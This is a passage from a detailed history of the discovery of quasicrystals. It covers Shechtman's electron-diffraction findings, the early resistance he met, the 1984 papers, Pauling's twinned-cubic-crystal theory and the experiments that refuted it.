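Each of these spots is 1.618 times as far out as the one before, the same ratio that appears in Shechtman's pentagons. All other pairs of whole numbers also give spots, so between any two spots there are infinitely many more. Nearly all of them are too faint to see, so the pattern looks like a set of separate points.

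An ordinary three-dimensional crystal needs three whole numbers to label each diffraction spot, while a solid with icosahedral symmetry needs six, one for each fivefold axis. A 72-degree turn about one of these axes leaves that axis in place and cycles the other five, so it changes one set of six whole numbers into another. Three numbers are not enough, because the turn would introduce multiples of 0.618, the same obstacle as in the proof for periodic crystals.

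The six numbers can also be read as a position in an imaginary six-dimensional lattice that does repeat. The Fibonacci row comes from an ordinary square grid in a similar way. If you draw a line that rises 0.618 of a square for every square it crosses, keep only the grid points in a strip of the right width along it, and move each one to the nearest point on the line, the points land at long and short intervals in Fibonacci order. For an icosahedral solid, the grid has six dimensions and the line becomes a three-dimensional slice. Part of the mathematics already existed, since Carl Hermann had shown in 1949 that a symmetry forbidden in three dimensions may be allowed in more. Shechtman and his colleagues at the Bureau did not know in 1982 that a solid could be ordered in this way.

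### Two years without a paper

Shechtman had his main results within days but did not publish them for two and a half years. The Academy's account for the public says he met "complete opposition" and that some colleagues ridiculed him. He gave a milder account in NIST's *My Memories of John Cahn* (2016), his tribute after Cahn's death, recalling reactions at the Bureau ranging "from ridicule to interest".

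The harshest reaction came from the leader of Shechtman's research group. Shechtman told Smith that the man came to his office smiling, put a textbook on X-ray diffraction on his desk and asked him to read it. Shechtman replied that he taught the subject and that his finding was not in the book. Hours or days later (Shechtman could not remember which), the leader returned, called him "a disgrace to my group" and asked him to leave it. Shechtman found another group leader to take him in. He kept his office and laboratory, and the main change was reporting to a different secretary. He said the experience was not nice, but not traumatic either.

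The sources for this episode all go back to Shechtman, and the Academy also reports the request to leave as his recollection. There is no particular reason to doubt it, but retellings in which the Bureau expelled him go too far. Shechtman says that Cahn and Robert Mehrabian, the head of the laboratory, offered him a good permanent post in 1983, which he turned down to return to Israel. Hargittai and Hargittai met several of his former colleagues at NIST in November 2011 and found them warm and proud of him, but he had won the Nobel Prize a few weeks earlier, which may have made their recollections more favorable.

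Shechtman and Cahn remembered Cahn's role differently. Shechtman wrote in 2016 that Cahn was always encouraging and had challenged him to explain what they could learn from the material. Cahn remembered dismissing the pattern as twinning. He said in 1995 that they had discussed experiments to settle the question, then did not talk about the observation again until mid-1984. Cahn's version is probably closer to the truth, because it is less flattering to him and Shechtman was writing a tribute. Cahn also said that he had not seen the data in 1982, and that if he had, they would not have wasted two years.

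Hargittai and Hargittai note that Shechtman caused some of the delay himself, because he wanted a model that explained the pattern before he published it. According to Gratias and Quiquandon, the experts he consulted told him that fivefold crystals were impossible, which he knew, and that his sample must contain twinned crystals, which he had already looked for. Discussion at the Bureau then stopped. He finished his other work and went home in the autumn of 1983. In Nordic Life Science's *Dan Shechtman*, he later described the period before publication as an unpleasant year and a half.

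### Blech's model and the rejected paper

Ilan Blech, who had taught Shechtman at the Technion, was the first to help him explain the pattern. Shechtman and NIST say the two men began working together in Haifa after Shechtman's return in 1983, while Gratias and Quiquandon say they met at a congress in San Diego in spring 1984.

Blech's model put each manganese atom at the centre of an icosahedron with an aluminium atom at each of its twelve corners. The alloy has only six aluminium atoms for each manganese atom, so neighbouring icosahedra have to share corners. In the model they join along their edges, which makes them all point the same way, although their positions are otherwise random. Blech calculated the diffraction pattern of such a solid and found strong peaks where Shechtman had seen spots.

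The model was a reasonable first guess, but it was wrong. It made the alloy far less dense than it is, and by early 1985 measurements at the Bureau had shown that the manganese atoms sit in two kinds of site, both lopsided. Still, the model gave Shechtman the confidence to write a paper. He and Blech sent it to the *Journal of Applied Physics* in the summer of 1984, and the journal rejected it.

The surviving letter does not support the common view that this rejection was a sign of disbelief. Hargittai quotes the editor, Lester Guttman, who wrote that the paper would not reach the right readers through his journal and that this was "not a comment on the technical quality of your work". A polite editor might write this about a paper he did not believe, and the referee's report is lost, so the letter does not settle the matter. But Cahn's criticism of the manuscript makes Guttman's reason plausible.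 Cahn said that most of the manuscript was a conventional survey of aluminium–manganese alloys, with the new phase buried in half a paragraph, and he suspected that Shechtman had written it this way to get it past a referee. Shechtman and Blech sent the paper to a metallurgy journal, *Metallurgical Transactions*, which published it in 1985.

### The papers of November and December 1984

Shechtman returned to the Bureau that summer and gave Cahn the manuscript. Cahn did not believe Blech's model, but the experiments convinced him at once. In mid-August he presented them at a seminar in Santa Barbara, California, where Denis Gratias, a French crystallographer, told him why the pattern could not come from twins. Gratias joined Cahn and Shechtman at the Bureau at the end of the month. By mid-September the three had written a new paper, which left out the model and concentrated on the experiments.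 Shechtman added Blech's name out of loyalty, though Blech had not helped write this version.

The paper still had to pass the Bureau's internal review board. Cahn recalled that its members were afraid of "another polywater", a supposed new form of water that turned out to be ordinary water with impurities. The Bureau had embarrassed itself by publishing on it. The board asked local crystallographers to lecture on why fivefold symmetry was impossible, and its members were divided. Cahn's division chief, an old friend, asked him why he would ruin a wonderful reputation by putting his name on such a paper. Cahn told him to read it. The board approved the paper after what Cahn called a very careful inquiry.

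*Physical Review Letters* received the paper on 9 October 1984 and published it on 12 November. Its central claim was that the alloy "diffracts electrons like a single crystal" but has icosahedral symmetry, which no periodic solid can have. It also reported that the new phase forms from the melt as crystals do, by growing outwards from a starting point. The phase lasts indefinitely at room temperature but turns into ordinary crystalline Al₆Mn within a few hours at 350 °C and within minutes at 400 °C. Gratias knew from the mathematics of almost-periodic functions that a solid can produce sharp diffraction spots without being periodic, but the paper did not propose an arrangement of the atoms.

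Paul Steinhardt, a physicist at the University of Pennsylvania, and his student Dov Levine already had a candidate. In the 1970s the British mathematician Roger Penrose had found pairs of tiles, such as a fat and a thin rhombus, that can cover a floor but never in a repeating pattern. The British crystallographer Alan Mackay drew a circle at each corner of the tiles in such a tiling, shone light through the drawing and obtained a ring of ten bright spots. He published this in 1982, a year after warning that such a pattern "might go unrecognized if unexpected".

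Steinhardt came to the subject through computer simulations of a rapidly cooled liquid, in which about a thousand atoms had begun to line up icosahedrally. He and Levine extended Penrose's tilings to three dimensions and found that they contain families of parallel planes, spaced at long and short intervals in Fibonacci order. The diffraction pattern they calculated had sharp spots, which amazed Steinhardt. He then saw the manuscript by Shechtman's group, which NIST and the Academy say he was reviewing. He told Physics Today that he nearly jumped out of his seat when he reached the diffraction pattern.

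Levine and Steinhardt's paper appeared in the same journal on 24 December, six weeks after the first paper, and introduced the name "quasicrystals". They had worked out their pattern without knowing of Shechtman's, so they could not have adjusted it to match. The two patterns agreed closely along the fivefold and threefold axes, and the brightness of the spots agreed roughly. Along the twofold axes, Levine and Steinhardt predicted more spots than Shechtman had observed. Gratias and Quiquandon explain that their model corresponded to a slightly different type of six-dimensional lattice, which was found in other alloys a few years later.

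Physics Today noted in February 1985 that nobody yet knew how sharp the spots were. Electron diffraction showed their symmetry clearly, but it measured their positions and widths less precisely than X-rays would have, and the grains were still too small for X-rays. Slightly blurred spots would have fit a glass of aligned icosahedra like Blech's. The data also did not rule out an ordinary crystal with a very large repeating unit. That October, Pauling published a theory of this kind, in which twinning accounted for the symmetry.

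## Pauling's theory of twinned cubic crystals and its refutation

### Twinning combined with a large unit

Pauling published his theory in *Nature* in October 1985. He kept the rule that every well-ordered solid is periodic and argued that Shechtman's alloy consisted of ordinary cubic crystals, whose atoms repeat in identical cubic blocks. He proposed that these blocks were very large and that the crystals had grown together in fixed orientations that made the whole look icosahedral.

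Twinning alone and a large unit cell alone had each already failed to explain Shechtman's pattern, as Cahn describes in his 2001 article *Quasicrystals*. Five twinned cubic crystals do not quite fill a circle. Each spans 70.5 degrees instead of 72, so they leave a gap of 7.4 degrees, which would show up as strain or extra material. Twinning alone also could not explain why the pattern has no rows of evenly spaced spots. A single crystal with a large unit cell could produce a pattern without visible rows, because many of its possible spots might be too faint to see. The Bureau's group searched for such a crystal with cell edges of up to 2.5 nanometres and found none that fitted.

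Pauling's first unit, a cube with an edge of 2.67 nanometres containing 1,168 atoms, lay just outside that range. He arrived at it by fitting atoms together like solid balls, a method that had often worked for him. The large unit explained the lack of even rows, and the twinning explained the fivefold symmetry.

This was a reasonable hypothesis in 1985. Alloys with large cubic units exist. For example, crystallographers later found a compound of aluminium, palladium, chromium and iron whose unit is 4.05 nanometres across. Pauling's theory also made different predictions from the quasicrystal theory, so experiments could test it.

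However, Pauling was much too sure of his theory. He fitted his unit to the alloy's X-ray powder pattern, which shows how far each spot lies from the centre but not in which direction. According to Cahn, Pauling wrote that there was only 1 chance in 10,000 that his unit was wrong. Cahn objects that Pauling ignored the single-crystal pattern Shechtman's group had already published, which his unit could not fit.

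A powder fit proves less than Pauling thought, because a unit as large as his allows peaks that are very close together. Three whole numbers, h, k and l, label each spot in the diffraction pattern of a cubic crystal, and the spot's distance from the centre is proportional to √N, where N = h² + k² + l². The strongest peaks of aluminium–manganese come from layers of atoms about 0.21 nanometres apart. Pauling's unit was 2.67 nanometres across, which makes N about 162 for these peaks. The unit was also face-centred, which rules out about two thirds of the values of N, but the allowed peaks near there are still less than 1% apart on average. A measured peak would therefore usually lie within half a per cent of an allowed one, whether or not the theory was true. Many such matches together would be evidence only if the measurements were much more precise than half a per cent.

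### Units of 820 and 1,012 atoms

Pauling replaced the 1985 unit within fifteen months. Oregon State University's catalogue of his papers, *The Structure of Quasicrystals; Superconductivity*, lists a hand-numbered series of notes and calculations from June to October 1986. *So-called icosahedral and decagonal quasicrystals are twins of an 820-atom cubic crystal*, published in *Physical Review Letters* in January 1987, presented the new structure.

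In this version, the molten alloy already contains clusters of 104 atoms with icosahedral symmetry. Each cluster consists of twenty overlapping Friauf polyhedra, which are cages of 16 atoms around a central one. When the alloy freezes quickly, the clusters settle into a cubic arrangement like that of the atoms in β-tungsten, which has eight positions in each repeating unit. Eight separate clusters would contain 832 atoms, so neighbouring clusters would have to share a few atoms to bring the total to 820.

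The clusters made the theory more plausible, because an icosahedral cluster could also be the seed from which the twins grew. Pauling later specified that each cubic crystal shares one threefold axis and three mirror planes with its seed. The seed has ten threefold axes with two ends each, so twenty crystals can grow outwards from it. Growth from a seed explained why the twins would always have the right orientations, which would otherwise have been a very unlikely coincidence.

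Pauling's *Evidence from x-ray and neutron powder diffraction patterns* (1987) then estimated the unit's edge for aluminium–manganese at 2.3365 nanometres from X-rays and 2.3416 from neutrons, and at 2.4313 for an alloy of magnesium, aluminium and zinc. The new unit was smaller than the old one, but it had no face-centring to rule out peaks. About five in six whole numbers are a sum of three squares, so nearly every N was available. Near the alloy's strongest peaks, the possible positions were only about 0.4% apart, which made a chance fit easier than before.

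Pauling's work on an alloy of aluminium, copper and lithium shows how much freedom this left him. In January 1987 he wrote that the 820-atom structure was compatible with X-ray photographs of single grains of the alloy. Seventeen months later, Pauling (1988), in *Icosahedral quasicrystals as twins of cubic crystals containing large icosahedral clusters*, reported successfully labelling the spots in such photographs using a unit of 1,012 atoms with an edge of 2.570 nanometres. If two different units can both seem to fit the same kind of photograph, a successful fit is weak evidence that either is right, even though scientists often revise a model when they examine the data more closely.

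In another 1988 paper, Pauling examined small bumps in the X-ray curves of 17 rapidly cooled alloys. Other researchers usually treated such bumps as noise, but he read them as weak peaks and concluded that every alloy had either the 820-atom or the 1,012-atom unit. He had good reason to look there, because a cubic crystal with a large unit should produce many weak peaks, and at small angles their possible positions are far enough apart for a match to count as evidence. For layers 0.5 nanometres apart, for example, neighbouring positions differ by about 2% in a crystal with a 2.34-nanometre unit.

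This argument was weak because Pauling could choose between two units for each alloy and adjust the edge of either to fit some of the many small bumps in a noisy curve. Finding some real faint peaks would not have been enough, since the quasicrystal theory also predicts countless faint peaks. The peaks would have had to lie at positions predicted for a cubic crystal but not for an icosahedral quasicrystal.

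Pauling's later units were much larger. In November 1988 he proposed units of about 820 or 1,012 atoms for alloys of aluminium, copper, lithium and magnesium. By 1991 he was describing alloys of the same elements as having "large units". For an alloy of palladium, silicon and uranium, the 1991 paper gave figures more than ten times the earlier atom counts.

| Year | Alloy | Edge of the unit (nanometres) | Atoms in the unit |
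|---|---|---|---|
| 1985 | aluminium–manganese | 2.67 | 1,168 |
| 1987 | aluminium–manganese | 2.34 | 820 |
| 1988 | aluminium–copper–lithium | 2.57 | 1,012 |
| 1991 | palladium–silicon–uranium | 5.62 | about 12,100 |

### Looking for the twins

*Nature* printed replies to Pauling in 1986, and Shechtman was among the writers. In November 1987 Paul Heiney, Peter Bancel and Paul Horn, who had all worked on the 1985 X-ray measurements of aluminium–manganese, published a comment on the 820-atom paper in *Physical Review Letters*. Pauling's answer followed on the next page. By then the critics had evidence from several kinds of experiment.

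If the alloy consisted of twinned crystals, an electron microscope ought to show the boundaries between them. Shechtman's tests in 1982 had found none, but other researchers still suspected very small twins. R. D. Field and H. L. Fraser had seen mottling in the alloy on a scale of about 5 nanometres and interpreted it as tiny crystals.

Shechtman and Horowitz (1986), in *Studies of Icosahedral Quasicrystals*, reprint a 1985 paper in which Shechtman, Gratias and Cahn answered the suggestion that the mottling came from separate crystals. They tilted the specimen continuously under the microscope. If the crystals were separate, bright areas should have jumped from one to another as each reached the right angle. Instead they moved smoothly, which pointed to gradual strain in a single piece of material.

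The same paper includes images that show the pattern of the atomic arrangement. Pentagons appear throughout the images at several scales, whereas a simple twin has fivefold symmetry only around the centre where the crystals meet. The rows of bright spots also have long and short spacings in Fibonacci order, and the three men found no sign of an underlying repeating lattice.

Pauling's 1987 structure could account for some of the pentagons, because its clusters had fivefold axes, and he said it fitted the high-resolution images. But the clusters inside each crystal would still repeat every 2.34 nanometres, and a Fibonacci sequence never repeats. The images showed only short stretches of the sequence, so they were better evidence against a small repeating unit than against a large one.

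Other methods gave the same result. Elswijk, Bronsveld and De Hosson (1988), in *Field-ion-microscopy contradiction of the quasicrystal model based on twinning*, used a microscope that images individual atoms at the tip of a sharp needle. Steinhardt writes in his 2012 history *Quasicrystals* that "test after test failed to find any evidence of individual crystallites". Steinhardt opposed Pauling, but people who sympathised with Pauling agree. *The Equivalence Between Unit-Cell Twinning and Tiling in Icosahedral Quasicrystals* (2017) states that nobody has detected twin boundaries in quasicrystals, although it develops a twinning theory of its own.

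In 1990, Pauling was still arguing for his theory from microscope images. *Evidence from electron micrographs that icosahedral quasicrystals are icosahedral twins* described grains of aluminium–manganese from which researchers had dissolved the surrounding metal. The grains were clusters of twenty small lumps at the corners of a dodecahedron, where his theory placed the twenty crystals. However, a single quasicrystal that grows fastest along its threefold axes would also produce twenty lumps in those positions. The two theories differ about what is inside each lump. Pauling's theory implies that a beam passing through a single lump should give an ordinary cubic diffraction pattern, but the narrow-beam experiments had found no ordinary patterns even in very small regions.

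Another kind of test did not depend on the size of the unit, because it measured the immediate surroundings of an atomic nucleus, regardless of how atoms further away were arranged. In *Comment on 3D Penrose Tiling of the Icosahedral Quasicrystalline Phase*, Swartzendruber and Bennett (2015) recall two such experiments they had taken part in. One used the Mössbauer effect, in which nuclei absorb gamma rays at energies that depend slightly on their surroundings. Its results were inconsistent with metal atoms such as manganese sitting at the centres of icosahedra.

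The other experiment, published in 1987, used nuclear magnetic resonance, which detects the response of nuclei to a magnetic field. It compared the quasicrystal with Al₁₂Mn, an ordinary crystal in which an icosahedron of aluminium atoms surrounds each manganese atom, as in Pauling's structure. Swartzendruber and Bennett call the result very strong evidence against his model. Pauling could not have reconciled his model with this result by making the unit larger, though he could have done so by rearranging the atoms inside it.

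In 2015 Albert Prodan and two colleagues revived Pauling's idea, proposing that he had been right about twinning but had applied it on the wrong scale. In their version, the twins are the structure's smallest building blocks, two kinds of rhombohedron (a slanted cube) that also form three-dimensional Penrose tilings. Their calculated pattern closely matched the observed one. Swartzendruber and Bennett replied that the proposal extends crystallography but does not confirm Pauling's theory, and that a definite order among the blocks should be detectable. They added that the proposal does not explain why an alloy of holmium, magnesium and zinc grows with regular pentagonal faces.

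Shechtman, Gratias and Cahn had already warned in 1985 that if people redefined twinning to include twins too small for the microscope to resolve, the word would have "a new meaning, which would raise more questions than it would solve". A twin the size of one building block is too small for a crystal structure to repeat inside it, so Pauling's claim that the material is an ordinary crystal loses most of its meaning.

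### Why a larger unit could always fit

The peaks offered another test, because a cubic crystal cannot reproduce an icosahedral pattern exactly. In an icosahedral solid, the twenty spots at a given distance along the threefold axes merge into a single powder peak. A cubic crystal has only four threefold axes, so at most eight of those spots can lie along them. The others usually lie at a slightly different distance, so the peak splits.

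For example, suppose the edges of the cube line up with three of the icosahedron's twofold axes. For one size of the crystal's unit, eight of the spots have labels like (5, 5, 5) and the other twelve have labels like (0, 3, 8). The squares add up to 75 and 73, so the two parts of the peak are 1.4% apart. With a unit 2.6 times as wide, the labels become (13, 13, 13) and (0, 8, 21). The sums are 507 and 505, and the parts are only 0.2% apart. Pauling oriented his crystals differently, but the ten axes cannot all be equivalent in a cubic crystal, whatever its orientation.

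A larger unit also helps a cubic crystal imitate spots whose distances from the centre grow by the golden ratio, 1.61803. In a periodic crystal, every spot on a line through the centre is a whole number of equal steps from it, so the ratio of two distances is always a ratio of whole numbers. Ratios of neighbouring Fibonacci numbers, however, come very close to the golden ratio. The left-hand column of the table gives the step numbers of four bright spots, and the edge and the number of atoms are relative to those of the smallest unit.

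| Steps from the centre | Ratios of successive distances | Largest error | Edge | Atoms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5, 8, 13, 21 | 1.600, 1.625, 1.615 | 1.1% | 1 | 1 |
| 13, 21, 34, 55 | 1.6154, 1.6190, 1.6176 | 0.16% | 2.6 | 18 |
| 34, 55, 89, 144 | 1.61765, 1.61818, 1.61798 | 0.02% | 6.8 | 314 |

Each time the edge grows by a factor of 2.6, the error shrinks almost sevenfold. Since every measurement has some uncertainty, a large enough unit always makes the error too small to detect. This is also true for patterns unrelated to the golden ratio, because a larger unit always puts the possible spots closer together. A more precise experiment could therefore rule out a particular unit, but not the claim that the material was a twinned crystal with some very large unit.

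Geometry doesn't limit the size of the repeating unit, but a large one is less plausible physically because a crystal has to assemble the unit from the melt and copy it many times, while the forces between atoms in a metal act mainly over short distances. If an 820-atom unit had to be 18 times as large to fit a better measurement, it would contain about 15,000 atoms. Another similar increase would bring it to about 260,000.

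Large units also made it harder to explain why no twins had been detected. A twin must contain at least several repeats of its unit to be an ordinary crystal, but any twins in aluminium–manganese had to be smaller than about 10 nanometres, because the narrow beam would have detected larger ones. About four of Pauling's 2.34-nanometre units fit into that distance, but fewer than two units of the 5.62-nanometre size he proposed for palladium–silicon–uranium would.

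### Stable alloys with sharp peaks

Aluminium–manganese was a poor material for settling the question. Its X-ray peaks are slightly blurred, so a small splitting could go undetected. Researchers often sharpen a crystal's peaks by annealing it, or heating it so that its atoms can move into better positions, but heat turns this alloy into an ordinary crystal. In 2012, Steinhardt still thought the data could not clearly show whether the alloy was a quasicrystal with defects or an icosahedral glass like the one in Blech's model.

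Steinhardt considers this glass, not Pauling's crystals, the serious rival to the quasicrystal theory. Evidence against twinning did not by itself prove that quasicrystals exist, because it usually fit the glass model equally well. Peter Stephens and Alan Goldman fully developed that model in 1986, and it gave surprisingly sharp diffraction peaks in about the right positions.

Critics also argued that no quasicrystal could form. The surroundings of any two places in a quasicrystal differ if compared far enough out, so the correct position for an atom arriving at the surface would seem to depend on distant atoms. Adding Penrose tiles to a patch one at a time, at random, soon produces gaps and mismatches. In 1988 George Onoda and colleagues found local rules for adding tiles that avoid this problem. Their tiling grows perfectly around a single defect at its centre, so there is no theoretical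 barrier to growing a nearly perfect quasicrystal, though their result does not show that atoms follow such rules.

In 1987 An-Pang Tsai, Akihisa Inoue and Tsuyoshi Masumoto in Japan reported the decisive material, an alloy of aluminium, copper and iron that stays icosahedral even when it cools very slowly. Slow cooling gives its atoms time to settle into their proper places, and its X-ray peaks are as narrow as the instrument can measure. This ruled out the icosahedral glass model, because the structure of such a glass would broaden the peaks.

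The new alloy's sharp peaks were a problem for Pauling too. They would have revealed smaller splittings, so his cubic unit cell had to be larger to keep the splittings hidden. His twins also had to be larger, because a crystal only a few nanometres across gives broad peaks, as a short Fibonacci row does. Pauling could say that the twins in aluminium–manganese were too small to see, but those in the new alloy would have had to be large enough to find easily with a microscope.

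Twinned crystals of roughly Pauling's kind were found in this family of alloys. In 1989 Marc Audier and Pierre Guyot described an aluminium–iron–copper material that was made of tiny crystals and had only pseudo-icosahedral symmetry. Such structures could therefore exist, and microscopists could recognise them, so their failure to find twins in the best samples is more convincing evidence that those samples were not twinned.

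Yamada, Takakura and Yamamoto (2024), in *Structure of face-centred icosahedral quasicrystals with cluster close packing*, call the 1987 alloy a milestone and list the similar alloys that soon followed, in which ruthenium or osmium replaced the iron. Tsai's group then found a family based on aluminium and palladium, including aluminium–palladium–manganese, which can grow into large single grains of very high quality. With a large grain, researchers can use X-rays to measure each spot's direction as well as its distance from the centre, whereas a powder pattern does not show the direction.

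Cahn describes such a measurement, in which the physicist Simon Moss and his colleagues recorded about 1,200 distinct peaks from a single grain of aluminium–copper–iron. They could label every peak with six whole numbers and a single length for the whole structure, as the quasicrystal theory requires. A cubic crystal with a large enough unit could still imitate this, but it would have to put all 1,200 peaks almost exactly where an icosahedral solid puts them and have no noticeable peaks anywhere else. The quasicrystal theory fitted the same peaks by adjusting only one length.

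About four years after the discovery, Steinhardt wrote in *'Quasicrystal' Investigation Is Mounting* that more than a hundred other icosahedral alloys were known and that two breakthroughs in the previous few months "appear to settle the issue".

Pauling's idea about clusters had some merit. Crystallographers know of many approximants, which are periodic crystals with large units whose atoms are packed locally much as in a quasicrystal of similar composition. They use the structures of approximants to work out those of quasicrystals. Cahn says both units Pauling proposed for aluminium–manganese would count as approximants, but that as far as he knew in 2001, nobody had reported finding either.

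### What Pauling conceded

Pauling's notes on the new aluminium–copper–iron alloy date from 1988 to 1990. In 1989 he visited the University of Pennsylvania to compare his theory with Bancel and Heiney's measurements of the alloy. According to Steinhardt, who worked there at the time, Pauling conceded that his model would now need unrealistically large units. He then offered to sponsor two papers in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, one by him and one by the Pennsylvania group.

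The journal's record supports part of this account. Pauling's paper ends on page 8599 of the November 1989 volume, and *Comment on a paper by Linus Pauling* (Bancel, Heiney and colleagues, 1989) begins on page 8600. Steinhardt was one of its four authors. By sponsoring the reply, Pauling helped his critics answer him in print, which Eddington never did for Chandrasekhar. Steinhardt writes that the two papers together clearly showed that the quasicrystal theory was better.

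Pauling did not give up the theory in his paper. Its title still describes icosahedral quasicrystals as twins of cubic crystals, now built from complexes of about 5,000 atoms. Each unit must contain at least one complex, so it would have at least six times as many atoms as the unit he proposed in 1987. Steinhardt, one of Pauling's opponents in the dispute, reports the concession from a private conversation. If his account is accurate, Pauling published the theory after admitting that its units were implausibly large.

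Swartzendruber and Bennett mention another possible sign that Pauling changed his mind. They quote from a 2013 newspaper interview in which Shechtman recalled a letter from Pauling proposing that they write a joint paper on "quasi-periodic materials" with Shechtman's name first. They take this to mean that Pauling was almost convinced, and say that his failing health prevented the collaboration. The phrase "quasi-periodic materials" is striking from someone who denied that such materials existed, but the offer does not show that Pauling had accepted them, since he may have hoped to persuade Shechtman.

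Pauling seems to have conceded in private that his units had become too large, but he did not withdraw the theory in print. After the visit to Pennsylvania, he defended twinning in his 1990 paper on the dodecahedral clusters and his 1991 paper with the 12,100-atom unit. His research notes on an alloy of aluminium, manganese and silicon continue into 1993, the year before he died.

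## How far Pauling's opposition held quasicrystals back

Popular accounts often blame Pauling for the slow acceptance of quasicrystals. In *Adversity, Quasicrystals and a Nobel*, a post for the Lindau Nobel Laureate Meetings, Mihai (2022) writes that Pauling's influence kept many researchers sceptical even while others were reproducing Shechtman's results. If so, there should be signs that researchers deferred to Pauling or stopped work because of him.

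### The "quasi-scientists" remark

Pauling's best-known insult, that there are no quasicrystals, only "quasi-scientists", was aimed at Shechtman, who is also the main source for it. In *Quasi-Periodic Crystals* (2013), Shechtman writes that Pauling said it at an American Chemical Society conference at Stanford, in front of thousands of scientists. He gives no date, and the article misdates his own discovery to 1992, so the details of his account may not be reliable. He later adapted the insult for the title of an article for young readers, *Quasi-Crystal, Not Quasi-Scientist* (2021).

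Other versions of the remark differ. In the blog Skeptical Science's retelling of Shechtman's story, the audience numbers in the hundreds. In Academia Europaea's version, Pauling begins, "Rest easy, my friends." Physics Today reports that he "often said" it but names no occasion. That fits Shechtman's recollection that Pauling "would stand on those platforms and declare" it, which appears in a New York Times article excerpted on a Portuguese blog, Espectador Interessado (2011). Popular Science's *Chemist Once Accused of ‘Quasi-Science’ Wins Nobel For Quasicrystal Discovery* (2011) takes the remark from the news agency AFP, in exactly the words Shechtman used, so AFP probably got it from him too.

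None of these accounts cites a recording, a conference programme or a letter from Pauling's lifetime. The dated ones appeared in 2011 or later, at least 17 years after he died. Pauling may well have said something of the kind, perhaps more than once, but the exact words and the size of the audience are uncertain. None of the accounts names anyone who gave up on quasicrystals because of the joke.

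Pauling was more polite in writing. He used the word "quasicrystals" in the titles of his own papers, though once with "so-called" in front. When Hargittai asked him about quasicrystals in the autumn of 1993, he accepted the experiments and even the name. He rejected only the interpretation, and still maintained that they were twins of cubic crystals. He wrote that it was "not surprising that these crystals exist" and claimed that he and his associates had reported the first such compound, of magnesium, zinc and aluminium, in 1952.

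### How the field grew

Research on quasicrystals was under way well before Pauling published his first objection in October 1985. Within days of Shechtman's November 1984 paper, he was getting calls from scientists who had made the alloy and seen the same pattern. A few months later, the paper dominated an international conference on mathematical crystallography, according to Riordon's 2003 article in the American Physical Society's newspaper, *Metallic Phase with Long-Range Orientational Order and No Translational Symmetry*. Hans-Rainer Trebin moved to the University of Stuttgart in 1985, immediately started working on quasicrystals and built a research group there.

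Pauling's objections did not stop this growth. The first international meetings on quasicrystals had taken place by 1986, and Shechtman gave a hundred lectures around the world in the four years after the paper. In 1987, the year Pauling published his 820-atom structure, the American Physical Society gave Shechtman its award for new materials.

By January 2003 the 1984 paper had been cited 2,155 times, or about 120 times a year, making it the eighth most cited paper in the history of *Physical Review Letters*. Citations don't necessarily show agreement, since Pauling's supporters would have cited the paper too. An average over 18 years also can't show whether the field grew more slowly while Pauling was attacking it. But these figures make it unlikely that he kept most researchers away.

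The dispute may even have drawn scientists to quasicrystals. Academia Europaea's biography of Shechtman argues that it did, and that their experiments then swung opinion his way. Some experiments, such as the field-ion microscope study by Elswijk and colleagues, were certainly responses to Pauling. Without him, fewer people might have looked so hard for twins.

The worst episodes in Shechtman's story came before Pauling was involved, when his group leader asked him to leave and his first manuscript was rejected. Mihai and Popular Science both tell the story of the group leader just before Pauling's insult, so readers could easily take the two as parts of one campaign. In his 2013 article and his interview with Nobel Media, Shechtman does not mention losing any grant, post or paper because of Pauling. Pauling's opposition may have harmed other researchers, who would rarely learn why they were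 refused money, but nobody seems to have documented a case.

### Why crystallographers held back

Most crystallographers doubted quasicrystals at first, as Pauling did, but they had reasons of their own. Shechtman told Nobel Media that the International Union of Crystallography did not accept his results between 1984 and 1987 because they came from electron microscopes and not from X-rays. He conceded that the critics had a point about precision, but said it did not affect the symmetry. Sven Lidin, a member of the Nobel committee, told Howes (2011) that there were many good reasons to think Shechtman was wrong, and that only a close look at the experiment showed how thorough it had been.

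The way the doubts ended also suggests that Pauling was not their main cause. In 1987 colleagues in France and Japan grew quasicrystals large enough for X-rays and sent Shechtman the diffraction patterns. He showed them at the Union's congress in Perth, Australia, and remembers the reaction as "OK, Danny, now you are talking." Pauling had not changed his mind, so if crystallographers had mainly been deferring to him, the new patterns should have made little difference.

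Pauling's influence was probably greater among chemists. Shechtman writes that members of the American Chemical Society supported Pauling, and Hargittai writes that dissenters could point to the opinion of the most revered chemist of the time. Neither names any of these people. According to Shechtman, opposition ended when Pauling died in 1994, but Hargittai says that many of Pauling's followers remained reluctant to accept the discovery, out of respect for his memory, until the Nobel Prize settled the matter. Both could be right if the followers stopped arguing in public but did not change their minds. Deference of this kind would have slowed the field little, because these chemists were mostly not working on quasicrystals.

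### Access to the *Proceedings*

Pauling's membership of the US National Academy of Sciences made it easier for him to publish. In the 1980s, papers reached the Academy's *Proceedings* through its members, who could submit their own work or that of others. Pauling published most of his later papers on quasicrystals there. He also submitted his critics' 1989 reply for them.

This privilege probably affected the length of the dispute more than its outcome. Pauling had already put his case in *Nature* and *Physical Review Letters*, which gave Academy members no such privilege and also published his critics. But by 1989, when his units had grown to thousands of atoms, an ordinary journal might have been less willing to publish him. The *Proceedings*, a respected journal, continued to publish his theory until 1991.

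### "Alone against the world"

Shechtman told Howes that at first he was alone against the world, and in the end Pauling was. Shechtman was largely alone from 1982 to 1984, although Blech joined him towards the end of that time, but he was not alone after publication. He told Howes that even after publication believers were few and non-believers many, but his 2013 article describes a growing community of young researchers and eminent scientists from several fields.

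Steinhardt's account supports this. He told Howes that by 1984 he and Levine were calculating diffraction patterns "to tell people how to look for it", so Shechtman had independent theoretical support almost as soon as he published. Steinhardt also said that a visiting colleague, not a journal editor, showed him the paper by Shechtman's group.

The second half of the summary is more accurate. NNV's *Danny Shechtman*, a Dutch profile, also reports that the opposition up to 1994 came mainly from one person. This claim does not quite fit Shechtman's statement that the American Chemical Society's members supported Pauling.

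Shechtman and Pauling stayed on speaking terms and wrote to each other until Pauling died. Shechtman once travelled to Pauling's laboratory and lectured to him for an hour, after which Pauling said, "Danny, I don't know how you do that." Shechtman took this to mean that Pauling did not understand electron microscopy, which is plausible, though Pauling may also have been politely ending the conversation. Shechtman told Nordic Life Science that the fight was unpleasant at first but that he came to like it.

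Some accounts go further and say that Pauling gave in. Frontline's *The crystal gazer* (2011) says he was among the scientists who "finally conceded", but his answer to Hargittai in 1993 shows that he had not conceded by then. He was perhaps moving towards acceptance when he proposed a joint article, but the proposal is weaker evidence than it first appears. The phrase "quasi-periodic materials", which seems unlike Pauling, is known only from Shechtman's recollection of the letter, and Shechtman told Riordon that he prefers that term himself. Pauling may have written something else.

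### A new definition, a natural quasicrystal and a Nobel Prize

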